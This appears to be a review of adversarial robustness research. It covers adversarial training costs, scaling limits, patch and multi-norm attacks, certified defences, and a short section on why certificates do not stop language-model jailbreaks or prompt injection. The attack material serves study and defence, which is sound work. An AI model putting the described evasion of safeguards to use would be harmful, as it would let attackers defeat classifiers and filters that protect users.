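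Designers can save compute by training with one attack step instead of ten, but the network sometimes learns to resist that quick attack while losing its resistance to stronger ones, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that half of the runs with one fast method failed this way. With a safeguard, all four runs succeeded and averaged 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small network. Only a method with several attack steps did better in that comparison, and it took several times as much compute.

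Robust accuracy is also an average, and an attacker who can choose the image will choose one that is easy to attack. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) tested how vulnerable the weakest inputs can be. They deliberately mislabelled 1% of the training images, picking ones that looked easy to flip, and then trained the network adversarially as usual. Where the network had learned the wrong label, they tried to restore the right one with a change of at most 8/255. They succeeded 91.10% of the time, compared with 36.82% for a standard attack on ordinary images.

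The comparison probably exaggerates the danger, because pushing a mislabelled image back towards its true category should be easier than pushing a normal image out of its own. But real training sets also contain mislabelled images, and the network's overall robust accuracy hardly changed, so a standard test would have missed these weak points.

### What it costs in ordinary accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report a model's clean accuracy without giving an ordinary model's score for comparison. Bunzel made that comparison for all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench leaderboards. The ordinary models included the best and the median on public leaderboards, the best available in the year each adversarially trained model appeared, and one with the same network design.

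| Benchmark and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.01 points | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.71 points | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.47 points | 17.47 points |
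| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.88 points | 8.52 points |

Comparing a robust model with an ordinarily trained model of the same architecture gives a fairer measure of how much adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy. The best ordinary model on CIFAR-10 scores 99.5%, but many robust models use an older architecture that scores only 96.0% after ordinary training. For those models, 3.5 points of the gap to the best model come from the architecture, not adversarial training. Comparing models from the same year doesn't solve this, because ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 had already reached 99.37% by 2019.

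For 94 models, nobody had published a score for an ordinary model of the same design, so Bunzel used a closely related one. With exact matches only, the gap on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 13.96 points, the two CIFAR-10 gaps grow slightly to 7.92 and 4.04, and the ImageNet gap stays the same. These figures may still understate the gap, because about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models had extra training data, which would have helped an ordinary model too.

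The averages also include many old models, and newer ones do better. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. The ten most robust ImageNet models are on average 13.06 points behind the best ordinary model but only 4.56 points behind the median ordinary model.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and helps only when someone attacks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the average robust model loses 7.59 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images and gains 53.44 on attacked ones, assuming that an undefended model gets every attacked image wrong. If all mistakes were equally bad, adversarial training would be worthwhile only if more than about one input in eight were an attack. For the top model on RobustBench, compared with the leaderboard's own undefended network, the loss is 1.10 points and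 the gain is 73.71, so the threshold falls to about one in 70.

Few systems face that many attacks, so adversarial training is usually justified only if a successful attack would do far more damage than an ordinary mistake. That might be true of a scanner that looks for weapons in luggage, but adversarial training would be hard to justify for a program that sorts holiday photographs.

### Would more computing power solve the problem?

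Since larger networks and datasets have helped so much, it is natural to ask how far they could go. Bartoldson and colleagues, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, trained networks of eight sizes, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters. Their synthetic datasets ranged from 5 million to 100 million images and varied in quality. For data of a given quality, they fitted this formula to the results:

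loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that the team estimated. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow. The last term, E, is constant, so it is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data.

The formula was good enough to guide the design of better models. It indicated that the previous record holder had used too large a network and too little data. The team then trained a network less than a third as large with the same amount of computing, and it beat the old record by almost a percentage point.

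Even with unlimited, perfect data, the formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their best model needed a little over 10^21 operations, about a billionth as many.

An extrapolation that long could easily be wrong, and it assumes training methods stay as they were in 2024. A more efficient method, which the team called for, would change the forecast. So far the improvement has been modest. The transformer Wu and colleagues trained is 1.26 points ahead of the Livermore model.

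### When the attacked image no longer fits its label

The predicted ceiling near 90% raised the possibility that the benchmark was flawed. CIFAR-10 tests assume that a change of 8/255 never alters what a picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, labelled the attacked images.

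The three people labelled about 64% of these images correctly on average. The team assumed they would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, which would make their accuracy on the whole test set 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

The team classed 727 of the images as invalid because too few labellers could confidently identify the right object. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a picture of something else, and most labellers made the same mistake as the model. The rest were too unclear to identify.

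Invalid images are partly a sign that adversarial training works. An attack on an undefended network can succeed with changes that look like faint noise, but a robust network resists most of that noise, so the attack has to alter what the picture seems to show. In a photograph 32 pixels wide, a change of 8/255 per pixel is sometimes enough to do this. Earlier research that the team cites also found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones.

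The benchmark therefore makes robust models look worse than they are, and a score of 100% is probably impossible. If a picture looks like a dog to most people after an attack, a model that answers "dog" has not made a security error. Without the 727 invalid images, the Livermore model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. But most of its failures, 1,902 images or 19% of the test set, were on pictures that people could still read well enough for the team to count them as valid.

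The study had only three human participants, all of them on the research team. It also provides little evidence about larger photographs, where the same budget might leave the subject easier to recognise.

### Attacks outside the training budget

All the robust accuracies so far come from tests that used the same kind and size of change as the training, but real attackers can use other kinds of change or larger ones.

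Even a change in the size of the budget can alter which model looks best, because robust accuracy falls faster for some models than for others as the budget grows. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranked defences at budgets other than the ones RobustBench uses. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places under L2. On ImageNet, all ten models tested moved by at least two places under L-infinity. The top model on the leaderboard might therefore not be the best one against a slightly stronger attacker.

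Changing how an attack's size is measured matters more. An L-infinity budget limits how much each pixel can change, so training with one does not prepare a network for large changes to a few pixels. The L1 measure adds up the sizes of all the changes, so an attacker can concentrate them on a few pixels. Scionis and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks do not cover such concentrated attacks.

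*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) tested ten L-infinity-trained models from RobustBench against attacks using several measures of perturbation size. On average, accuracy under the worst measure was 23.5 points lower than under L-infinity, and L1 attacks consistently lowered accuracy the most. The size of the drop is only a rough guide, because it depends on which perturbation budgets one treats as comparable and because the paper gives three of the ten models scores that belong to other models on RobustBench. Still, a drop is what one would expect, since the models were trained against L-infinity attacks.

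Designers can train a model against several measures of perturbation size at once, but it then classifies few images correctly under all of the corresponding attacks. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) describes a model made of several specialised networks, with a component that decides how much to rely on each for a given image. The model withstood L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks on 18.23% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 15.86% for the best rival method. On a 100-category version of ImageNet, it withstood them on 39.65% of images, compared with 37.52%. Despite these improvements, the model is still far from secure, because it fails on most images when the attacker can choose among the three measures.

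Some attacks don't fit any of these budgets well. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can change many pixels by much more than 8/255, although a person would barely notice. A patch, a pattern that an attacker pastes or prints onto part of a scene, can change the pixels it covers by any amount. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested patches on ten ImageNet classifiers. Patches lowered the accuracy of one, ResNet-18, from 76.08% to 29.78%, and adding random noise lowered it further, to between 1.64% and 3.40% depending on the type of noise. The classifiers appear not to have been adversarially trained, so these figures show how much damage patches can do, not how much adversarial training would help.

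Resistance can carry over between closely related attacks. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), researchers gave an image classifier extra training on pictures overlaid with geometric patterns. The retrained versions also resisted patterns with different shapes. One such pattern fooled the original classifier 3.3 times as often as it fooled the least resistant retrained version. The retrained versions also resisted a pattern turned by 45 degrees, but this is weaker evidence because that pattern fooled the original classifier only 25.8% of the time.

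A designer who knows which attacks to expect can therefore train a system against them and close variations on them. But attackers can see which attacks a published defence covers and choose different ones.

### Robust models don't categorise as people do

If a network resists tiny changes because it has learned to recognise objects as people do, it might also resist changes much larger than those used in training. Earlier studies gave some reason to hope for this, because they had found that images designed to change a robust network's answers also tend to influence people. Reznik and colleagues tested the idea directly on four robust ImageNet classifiers.

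Researchers used an image generator to search for pictures on which two classifiers disagreed with high confidence. For example, one classifier might label a picture a lion while the other labelled it a race car. They made 1,008 such pictures using eight categories. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

The people mostly agreed with one another. The majority answer of the other viewers predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. The classifiers matched people's choices on the pictures that targeted them only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than a coin toss. They did no better even on pictures where all ten people agreed.

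Part of that result follows from the design. The two classifiers always gave different answers and people had only two options, so exactly one classifier matched each choice, and the average for the four had to be 50%. But a model that classified the pictures as people do could have scored far above the others. Reznik and colleagues simulated this by generating artificial human answers from each classifier's predictions in turn. That classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9% in the simulation, but no classifier stood out when real people answered.

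A second test avoids the problem by showing the same pictures to 17 other robust models that had played no part in creating them. On average, these models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The team had chosen pictures that robust classifiers disagreed about, so agreement would presumably be higher on ordinary photographs. Among the 17 models, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people noticeably more often.

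None of these mistakes contradicts the models' robustness claims, because the pictures are not slight alterations of real photographs. Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer throughout a small region around each training image. It doesn't directly teach the network where the boundaries between categories should be outside those regions, so an attacker who can submit an entirely new picture has many possible pictures to search for mistakes.

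## What does certified robustness guarantee?

A robustness certificate guarantees that no change to an input within a stated distance can alter a model's answer. It doesn't prove that the answer is right, and researchers can certify only small distances. For full-size photographs, the certificates described below cover changes of less than 1/255 to each pixel value.

### What the proof covers

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review of ten years of research on one type of certifiable network, call a classifier f robust at an input x, for a radius ε, if

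f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x

A certificate is a radius around an input within which the model's prediction has been proved not to change. Each input needs its own certificate, which holds only for one way of measuring distance, such as L-infinity or L2.

A certified prediction can be wrong, because the definition of certified robustness doesn't include the correct label. If a model confidently calls a cat a dog, a certificate only guarantees that it will also call every slightly altered version of the picture a dog. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at the chosen radius.

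Certified accuracy is a lower limit on robust accuracy, because a certifier may fail to find a proof for an input that is robust. Accuracy under an attack such as AutoAttack is an upper limit, so the true figure lies between the two.

A network can be robust without anyone being able to prove it. In the worst case, the time an exact check takes grows exponentially with the size of the network. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) tried to verify several small adversarially trained networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, but could not verify any of the first ten images. Designers who want certificates usually have to build or train the network with proof in mind.

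### Interval bounds

One method follows ranges of values through the network instead of single values. If a pixel has the value 0.5 and the attacker may shift it by up to 0.1, its range is 0.4 to 0.6. The certifier uses the pixel ranges to work out the lowest and highest value that each unit in the first layer could take, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the output. If the lowest possible score for the current label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no permitted change can alter the label.

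The ranges are usually too wide, because the method treats units as independent even when they depend on the same pixels. Suppose one unit doubles the pixel, giving a range of 0.8 to 1.2, and another copies it, giving 0.4 to 0.6. The next layer subtracts the copy from the double. The result always equals the pixel, so it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. But the interval method subtracts the highest copy from the lowest double, and the lowest copy from the highest double, which gives 0.2 to 0.8. If the network's answer changes when the result falls below 0.3, the method can't certify the answer, even though no permitted change to the pixel lowers the result that far. Later layers widen the ranges further.

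Designers deal with this by training the network so that its ranges stay narrow. Oddly, training with more precise bounds tends to produce worse networks. One proposed explanation, mentioned by Melis and colleagues, is that precise bounds make the training objective harder to optimise. The best recent methods combine crude interval bounds with adversarial training.

Melis and colleagues trained a network to copy an adversarially trained "teacher" on attacked images, while penalising it when its interval bounds allowed a wrong answer. They then tried to certify the network's robustness with a slower, more precise verifier. The table shows their results for L-infinity changes. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

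| Dataset and radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

At 8/255, the last two columns differ by less than a percentage point, so a better attack could barely change the result. The teacher, which had the same architecture, scored 73.55% on unaltered images and 41.99% under AutoAttack. The certifiable network had almost 20 points less clean accuracy and about five points less measured robustness, but its designers could prove most of the robustness that remained.

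### Lipschitz networks

Another approach is to limit how fast a network's output can change. The Lipschitz constant, L, is the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change to its input. If L is 1, moving the input by a distance of 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.1. For L2 changes, the certificate then follows from the network's scores for the possible labels:

certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) ÷ (√2 × L)

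The √2 allows for the worst case, in which the leading score falls while the runner-up's score rises. With L = 1 and a lead of 0.34, the certified radius is 0.34/√2 ≈ 0.24.

Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary network gave the right label a lead of 10.2, but changing the image by about 0.07 in the worst direction erased it. The network with a limited Lipschitz constant had a certified radius of 0.24, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.34. The size of a lead is therefore a poor measure of robustness without a limit on how fast the lead can shrink as the image changes.

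Most ordinary networks also have a Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows its exact value. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper limit, but it is usually too high to be useful because the layers rarely all magnify the same change as much as they can. If each of 20 layers can at most double a change, the product is about a million, and the certified radius shrinks accordingly.

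Designers avoid this by giving every layer a constant of 1, so that the product is also 1. They typically use orthogonal matrices, which can rotate or reflect a set of numbers but can't stretch it. Some add a training penalty that pushes the matrices towards orthogonality but doesn't quite guarantee it. Others use a formula that converts any set of parameters into an orthogonal matrix, or change the training step so that it moves from one orthogonal matrix to another. The training must also reward large leads, or the certificates will be valid but close to zero.

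*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) changed the training step and replaced convolutions, the usual image filters, with an operation that shifts some of the network's internal signals by one position. Shifting moves the signals without magnifying them. The resulting networks, released in January 2026, have up to two billion parameters and beat earlier Lipschitz networks on nearly every measure in the paper's comparison.

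| Dataset | Parameters | Clean accuracy | L2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 36/255 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 72/255 | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 108/255 | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 36/255 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% |

The two ImageNet rows come from separately trained networks, so no single model achieved both results.

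A radius of 36/255 can't be compared directly with the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, because the first is in L2 and the second in L-infinity. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, convert from L2 to L-infinity by dividing the radius by the square root of the number of values in the image. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so an L2 radius of 108/255 guarantees only about 1.9/255 per value against an attacker who changes all of them.

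More training data has raised certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt certified 43.3% of images at a radius of 108/255 when trained on the original photographs, and 54.9% when synthetic images were added. But Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds only about five percentage points, so each further gain of that size requires twice as much added data as the last.

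Larger networks have helped less on ImageNet. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by 0.9 points. BRONet, an earlier network with 86 million parameters and synthetic training data, had already reached 40.7%, half a point below the largest LipNeXt. The better of the two LipNeXt models is also much less accurate on unaltered photographs, classifying 57% correctly, compared with about 91% for the best ordinary ImageNet models.

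### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can produce certificates for almost any classifier, because it needs only the network's outputs. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies every copy and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this label, not to the original network's prediction.

The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. If pA is the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label, and pB is the probability for the runner-up, the certified L2 radius is

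r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for a probability of 50%, about 1.28 for 90% and about −1.28 for 10%. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The method works because moving an image a short distance moves its cloud of noisy copies with it, and the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one. Each label's share of the votes can therefore change only gradually. Brau and colleagues state that Φ⁻¹ of a label's vote share can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, which is 2 per unit in this example. For the winning label, this value starts at 1.28 and has to fall to 0 before the label can lose its majority. That takes a distance of at least 0.64, which matches the formula. Smoothing is therefore another way to limit a Lipschitz constant, using noise instead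 of special layers.

When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 covers only small changes to each value if an attacker changes them all. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. The certificate therefore covers changes of up to 0.64 ÷ 388, or about 0.4/255, to every value. The usual ImageNet test allows 4/255, almost ten times as much. An attack between those sizes might still fail, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that it will.

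Adding more noise won't close this gap. Covering 4/255 would take an L2 radius of about 6.1. With the same 90% vote, σ would have to be about 4.75. The noise would then typically be almost five times the difference between black and white, and the picture would be unrecognisable. A more decisive vote doesn't help enough either. If σ is 0.5 and all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the largest radius one can claim with 99.9% confidence is about 1.9.

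That confidence level is another limitation. Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. The certificate can therefore still be wrong. Hu and colleagues put the usual chance of this below 0.1%, but consider even that unacceptable where security is critical. Sampling error seems a much smaller worry than an attacker who exceeds the radius.

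Smoothing works with any network in theory, but in practice the network must have learned to recognise noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference this training makes with σ at 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the right label won a confirmed majority of votes for 63.4% of images with a noise-trained network and 8.4% with an ordinary one. On ImageNet, the figures were 56.5% and 0.4%.

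The noise-trained ImageNet model still had 34.6% certified accuracy at a radius of 1, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in other ways, but it suggests that smoothing remains competitive on large photographs when enough computation is available.

### The cost of certifying one image

Certifying an image can take anywhere from a fraction of a second to an impractically long time. Lin and colleagues measured the smoothing times below on Nvidia A100 processors, using 100,000 samples.

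| Method | Work for each image | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network | One ordinary run of the network | About the same as classifying the image |
| Interval bounds | One run that carries ranges through the network | Longer than an ordinary run, with more memory |
| Exact check of an adversarially trained network | A search through the network's possible behaviour | No result within 1,000 seconds |
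| Randomised smoothing | Tens of thousands of noisy runs | 9.8 seconds on CIFAR-10, 123.5 on ImageNet |
| Smoothing with more efficient statistics | Fewer noisy runs | 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10, 24.9 on ImageNet |

Certifying all 50,000 images in ImageNet's standard validation set would take one processor about 71 days at 123.5 seconds each. Researchers usually test smoothing on 1,000 images or fewer, according to Hu and colleagues. Smoothing is easy to spread across many processors, as Cullen and colleagues point out, but that doesn't help a small device. Lin and colleagues needed more than 11 minutes to certify a 32-pixel-wide image with a small network on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer.

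A Lipschitz network is the most practical option in the table for a system that has to respond immediately. Smoothing makes more sense for occasional decisions or for testing a model before release.

### A faster method that doesn't yield a proof

In April 2026, Lin and colleagues proposed a faster method called Laplace-bridged smoothing, which certified CIFAR-10 images in 0.7 seconds and ImageNet images in 10.8. The method never measures the vote that smoothing's formal guarantee is about, so it doesn't preserve that guarantee, although the team says it does.

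The method runs the network once on the clean image and calculates how the network's internal features respond to tiny changes in the pixels. It assumes this response stays linear under the noise, which gives an approximate bell curve for the label scores. It then replaces that curve with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that takes little compute to sample. Finally, it draws samples from this distribution, counts how often the leading label has the highest probability, and puts the result into the usual smoothing formula.

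The formula is valid only if pA is no higher than the label's true share of the noisy votes. Lin and colleagues apply a cautious limit for sampling error, but it covers only the error in sampling from their approximation, not the difference between the approximation and the real network. They prove a bound on part of that difference, the step from the bell curve to the Dirichlet distribution. But the bound contains an unspecified constant, leaves out the error from assuming linearity, and isn't used to calculate the radius.

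The linear assumption is also poor here. It is reasonable for small changes, but noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of about 28 (0.5 times the square root of 3,072). The ordinary network in Brau and colleagues' example could lose its entire lead within a distance of 0.07.

In the team's own tests without noise training, direct sampling confirmed a majority for the right label on 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images, while Laplace-bridged smoothing reported one on 85.4%. If both tests used the same network and images, as the set-up implies, the new method overstated the vote for about 77% of the images. Its output is therefore not a certificate, though it may be useful as a quick estimate.

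Software errors can also produce false certificates, even when the underlying theorem is valid. Brau and colleagues describe a team that formally verified a certification program and found exploitable errors in the reference software for an earlier Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the faulty software certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance.

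Approximate arithmetic is a subtler risk. A common way of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the estimate too small and the certified radius too large. LipNeXt uses low-precision numbers in training to save time, so Brau and colleagues warn that its Lipschitz constant is only as reliable as the arithmetic throughout the system.

### Do certificates make a system secure?

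Researchers disagree about how much security a certificate provides, even when the proof is sound and the software is correct. Cullen and colleagues argue in *Position* that certificates may offer more "security theater" than security. They make three main objections.

The first objection is that a model can have a certificate for a wrong answer. This is correct, and follows from the definition. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" never changes its answer, so every picture qualifies for a certificate of any size. Certified accuracy deals with this problem during testing, when the researchers know the right labels. Once the model is in use, nobody has those labels, and a certificate alone doesn't show whether an answer is right.

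Cullen and colleagues also object that a certificate doesn't show whether someone has already tampered with the input. An attacker can move an image across the boundary between two labels, then keep changing it until the wrong label is certified.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They consider a system that refuses to answer unless it can certify the input at a radius ε. They prove that if such a system answers, the input is not an adversarial example, assuming the attacker started with a genuine input and moved it by no more than ε.

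Both can be right. Suppose, for example, that a photograph of a cat lies 0.5 from the boundary between "cat" and "dog", and the system answers only if it can certify a radius of 0.3.

- An attacker who may move the image by 0.3 can bring it to within 0.2 of the boundary. The label is still "cat", but the system can't certify a radius of 0.3, so it refuses to answer.
- An attacker who may move the image by 0.9 can take it 0.4 past the boundary. The system certifies the answer "dog" and accepts it.

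The attacker has to move this image by at least 0.8 to get the wrong label accepted. Mangal and colleagues are right about the attacker who stays within 0.3, and Cullen and colleagues are right about the one who goes beyond it. The weaker attacker can still force the system to refuse genuine images, which may be enough to disrupt a service. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge this risk in a footnote.

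The third objection is that publishing certificates can help attackers by showing where an attack can't succeed, which narrows their search. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared attacks on certified models with and without this information. Using the certificates reduced the median size of successful changes to the input by more than 10%. None of these attacks broke a certificate, because all went beyond the certified radius. But smaller changes are harder to notice, so the researchers recommend keeping certificates secret.

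Hiding certificates would help only against some attackers. Anyone with white-box access to a Lipschitz network can calculate the certificate from its scores. A system that refuses uncertified inputs also reveals something about its certificates each time it answers or refuses. A defence that depends on hiding them would conflict with Kerckhoffs' principle. The reduction of about 10% is a reason not to show users certificates unnecessarily, but it isn't a strong argument against calculating them.

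Mangal and colleagues argue for certification mainly by comparing it with the record of broken defences. A better attack can lower a model's measured robust accuracy, but the model's accuracy under attacks of size ε provably can't fall below its certified accuracy at ε, whatever method the attacker uses. In that sense, certification ends the cycle in which one team proposes a defence and another breaks it.

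The certified accuracy result depends on several premises, including that the inputs come from the same source as the test images, apart from the attacker's changes. This premise often fails when a model moves from a benchmark to a real camera, which is a problem for every measured accuracy, not only certified accuracy.

The correct label must also stay the same throughout the radius. This is mostly true at the radii researchers can certify. It is a less safe assumption at a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where the Livermore team found that attacks had turned some pictures into convincing images of something else.

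The weakest premise is that the attacker stays within the radius. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the picture, and someone trying to fool a road-sign reader can use a sticker. Neither has a reason to keep the L2 distance below 1. Mangal and colleagues reply that resisting tiny changes is a minimum requirement, and that the same mathematics can cover some other changes, such as rotation by a limited angle. Both points are reasonable, but each new certificate covers only the changes its designer thought to describe.

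Certification therefore rules out a narrow class of attacks, but attackers can still use others. It is most useful where small changes are the main concern, and much less useful as evidence that a product is secure. The proof covers accidental changes within the radius as well as deliberate ones, including sensor noise and rounding errors.

Cullen and colleagues also worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other protections. Their support for this is mainly an analogy with privacy guarantees, and Mangal and colleagues note that few organisations use certified defences, so there has been little chance to observe the effect. Stating the radius in terms of a familiar attack would reduce the risk. "Certified at an L2 radius of 0.64" sounds more reassuring than "certified against changes of 0.4/255 to every pixel value", but for a 224-pixel-wide photograph it guarantees no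 more protection against such changes.

It is more debatable whether certified models will become accurate enough to use. Mangal and colleagues cite a proof that, if categories are far enough apart, some function is perfectly accurate, robust and easy to certify. They conclude that these goals do not fundamentally conflict, but acknowledge that training may not find such a function and that representing it may require a larger network. LipNeXt is some evidence for both sides, since it improved on earlier models but still misclassifies more than two in five unaltered ImageNet photographs.

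### Certificates for language models

Certification is harder for language models, partly because most of them use attention, a mechanism that multiplies parts of the input by one another to calculate how relevant each word is to the others. The output of such a multiplication can change faster and faster as the numbers grow, just as the slope of x² increases with x, so attention has no Lipschitz constant.

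Researchers have designed substitutes for standard attention that do have a Lipschitz bound, but so far they have used them more to keep training stable than to certify answers. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the type of network that uses attention, with Lipschitz certificates as large as those for convolutional networks.

Text also needs a different measure of distance, because a word can't be changed by 1/255 the way a pixel value can. Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 method that uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The method limits how much an edit can change each layer's output, and certifies a text with one run of the network.

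A certificate of this kind could be useful for a spam filter. If the filter has a certificate for two edits, a spammer can't get a blocked message through by misspelling one word. But adding a harmless sentence takes many more edits, so the certificate doesn't cover it. It also wouldn't cover the automated jailbreak mentioned earlier, which adds 20 text fragments to the end of a prompt.

Certificates are poorly suited to stopping jailbreaks, because a certificate covers only texts close to a particular one and a jailbreaker can type anything. If a developer certified that a model refuses one dangerous request and everything within five edits of it, a user could still make the same request in a different language. To cover every wording, the developer would have to define which texts have the same meaning. Mangal and colleagues doubt that anyone can formally specify similarity of meaning,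 even for images. Using a second model to judge similarity wouldn't solve the problem, because an attacker could fool that model too.

More guarantees are possible against prompt injection, because a developer can restrict what an agent does without proving anything about how its model processes text. These guarantees come from the design of the system around the model and don't need a measure of distance between inputs.

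## Do mathematical results rule out a full defence?

None of the main theorems on adversarial attacks rules out a full defence for image classifiers in general. The theorems show that robustness is impossible or hard to achieve for data with certain properties, which real photographs may not have. The results for language models do rule out a filter that judges every possible text correctly, which developers might want. But most of the proofs show only that a successful attack exists, not that someone could find it easily.

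### Geometry in many dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied artificial data from two hollow spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. Each data point was a list of 500 numbers, and a network had to decide which sphere the point lay on. One network made no errors on 20 million random test points. But a version of PGD that stayed on the inner sphere found errors that were on average only 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas two random points on that sphere are typically about 1.4 apart.

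The team proved that errors have to be this close. For any classifier that makes some errors on the inner sphere, in n dimensions,

average distance to the nearest error ≤ roughly Φ⁻¹(accuracy) ÷ √n

For a classifier that is right 99% of the time, Φ⁻¹ gives 2.33. Dividing this by the square root of 500, which is about 22.4, gives about 0.10. A typical point is therefore at most about 0.10 from an error, regardless of how the classifier works or where its errors lie.

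The proof uses the arrangement of errors that keeps them as far as possible from everything else, which is a single round cap, like the ice around a pole. On an ordinary globe, a cap with 1% of the surface begins 98% of the way from the centre to the pole, so most places are far from it. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole, so a cap with 1% of the surface begins only about 10% of the way from the centre to the pole.

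Improving accuracy increases the distance very slowly. To double it from 0.10 to 0.21, the classifier would have to cut its errors from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

The theorem doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and such classifiers exist for this data. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, suited to spheres, that learned to separate them perfectly when given enough training points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that classifies the same data almost perfectly, with or without an attack, after training on a modest number of points.

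The geometry of real images may also make defence easier. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data but lay at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. No real classifier makes errors in the hypothetical pattern, but the comparison shows that geometry alone doesn't force errors to be as close as the network's were.

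Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to data that fills a cube, as images do when each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. They considered any class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube. The share of that class that the classifier either gets wrong or can be made to get wrong, with an L2 change of at most ε, is at least

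1 − U × exp(−2πε²) ÷ (2πε)

U measures how tightly the images in the class cluster together. It is 1 if the images are spread evenly over the cube, like random static, and grows as they become more concentrated. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the formula gives 99.97%. In a CIFAR-10-sized image, ε = 1 is a change of about 4.6/255 to each value.

If the images in a class use only half the range of each of their 3,072 values, U rises to 2 to the power of 3,072, and the formula guarantees nothing until the change reaches about 85/255 per value. Photographs are in one respect even more concentrated, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. The formula is also weak for L-infinity budgets. At 8/255, the most common benchmark, its result is negative even for static, so it gives no guarantee.

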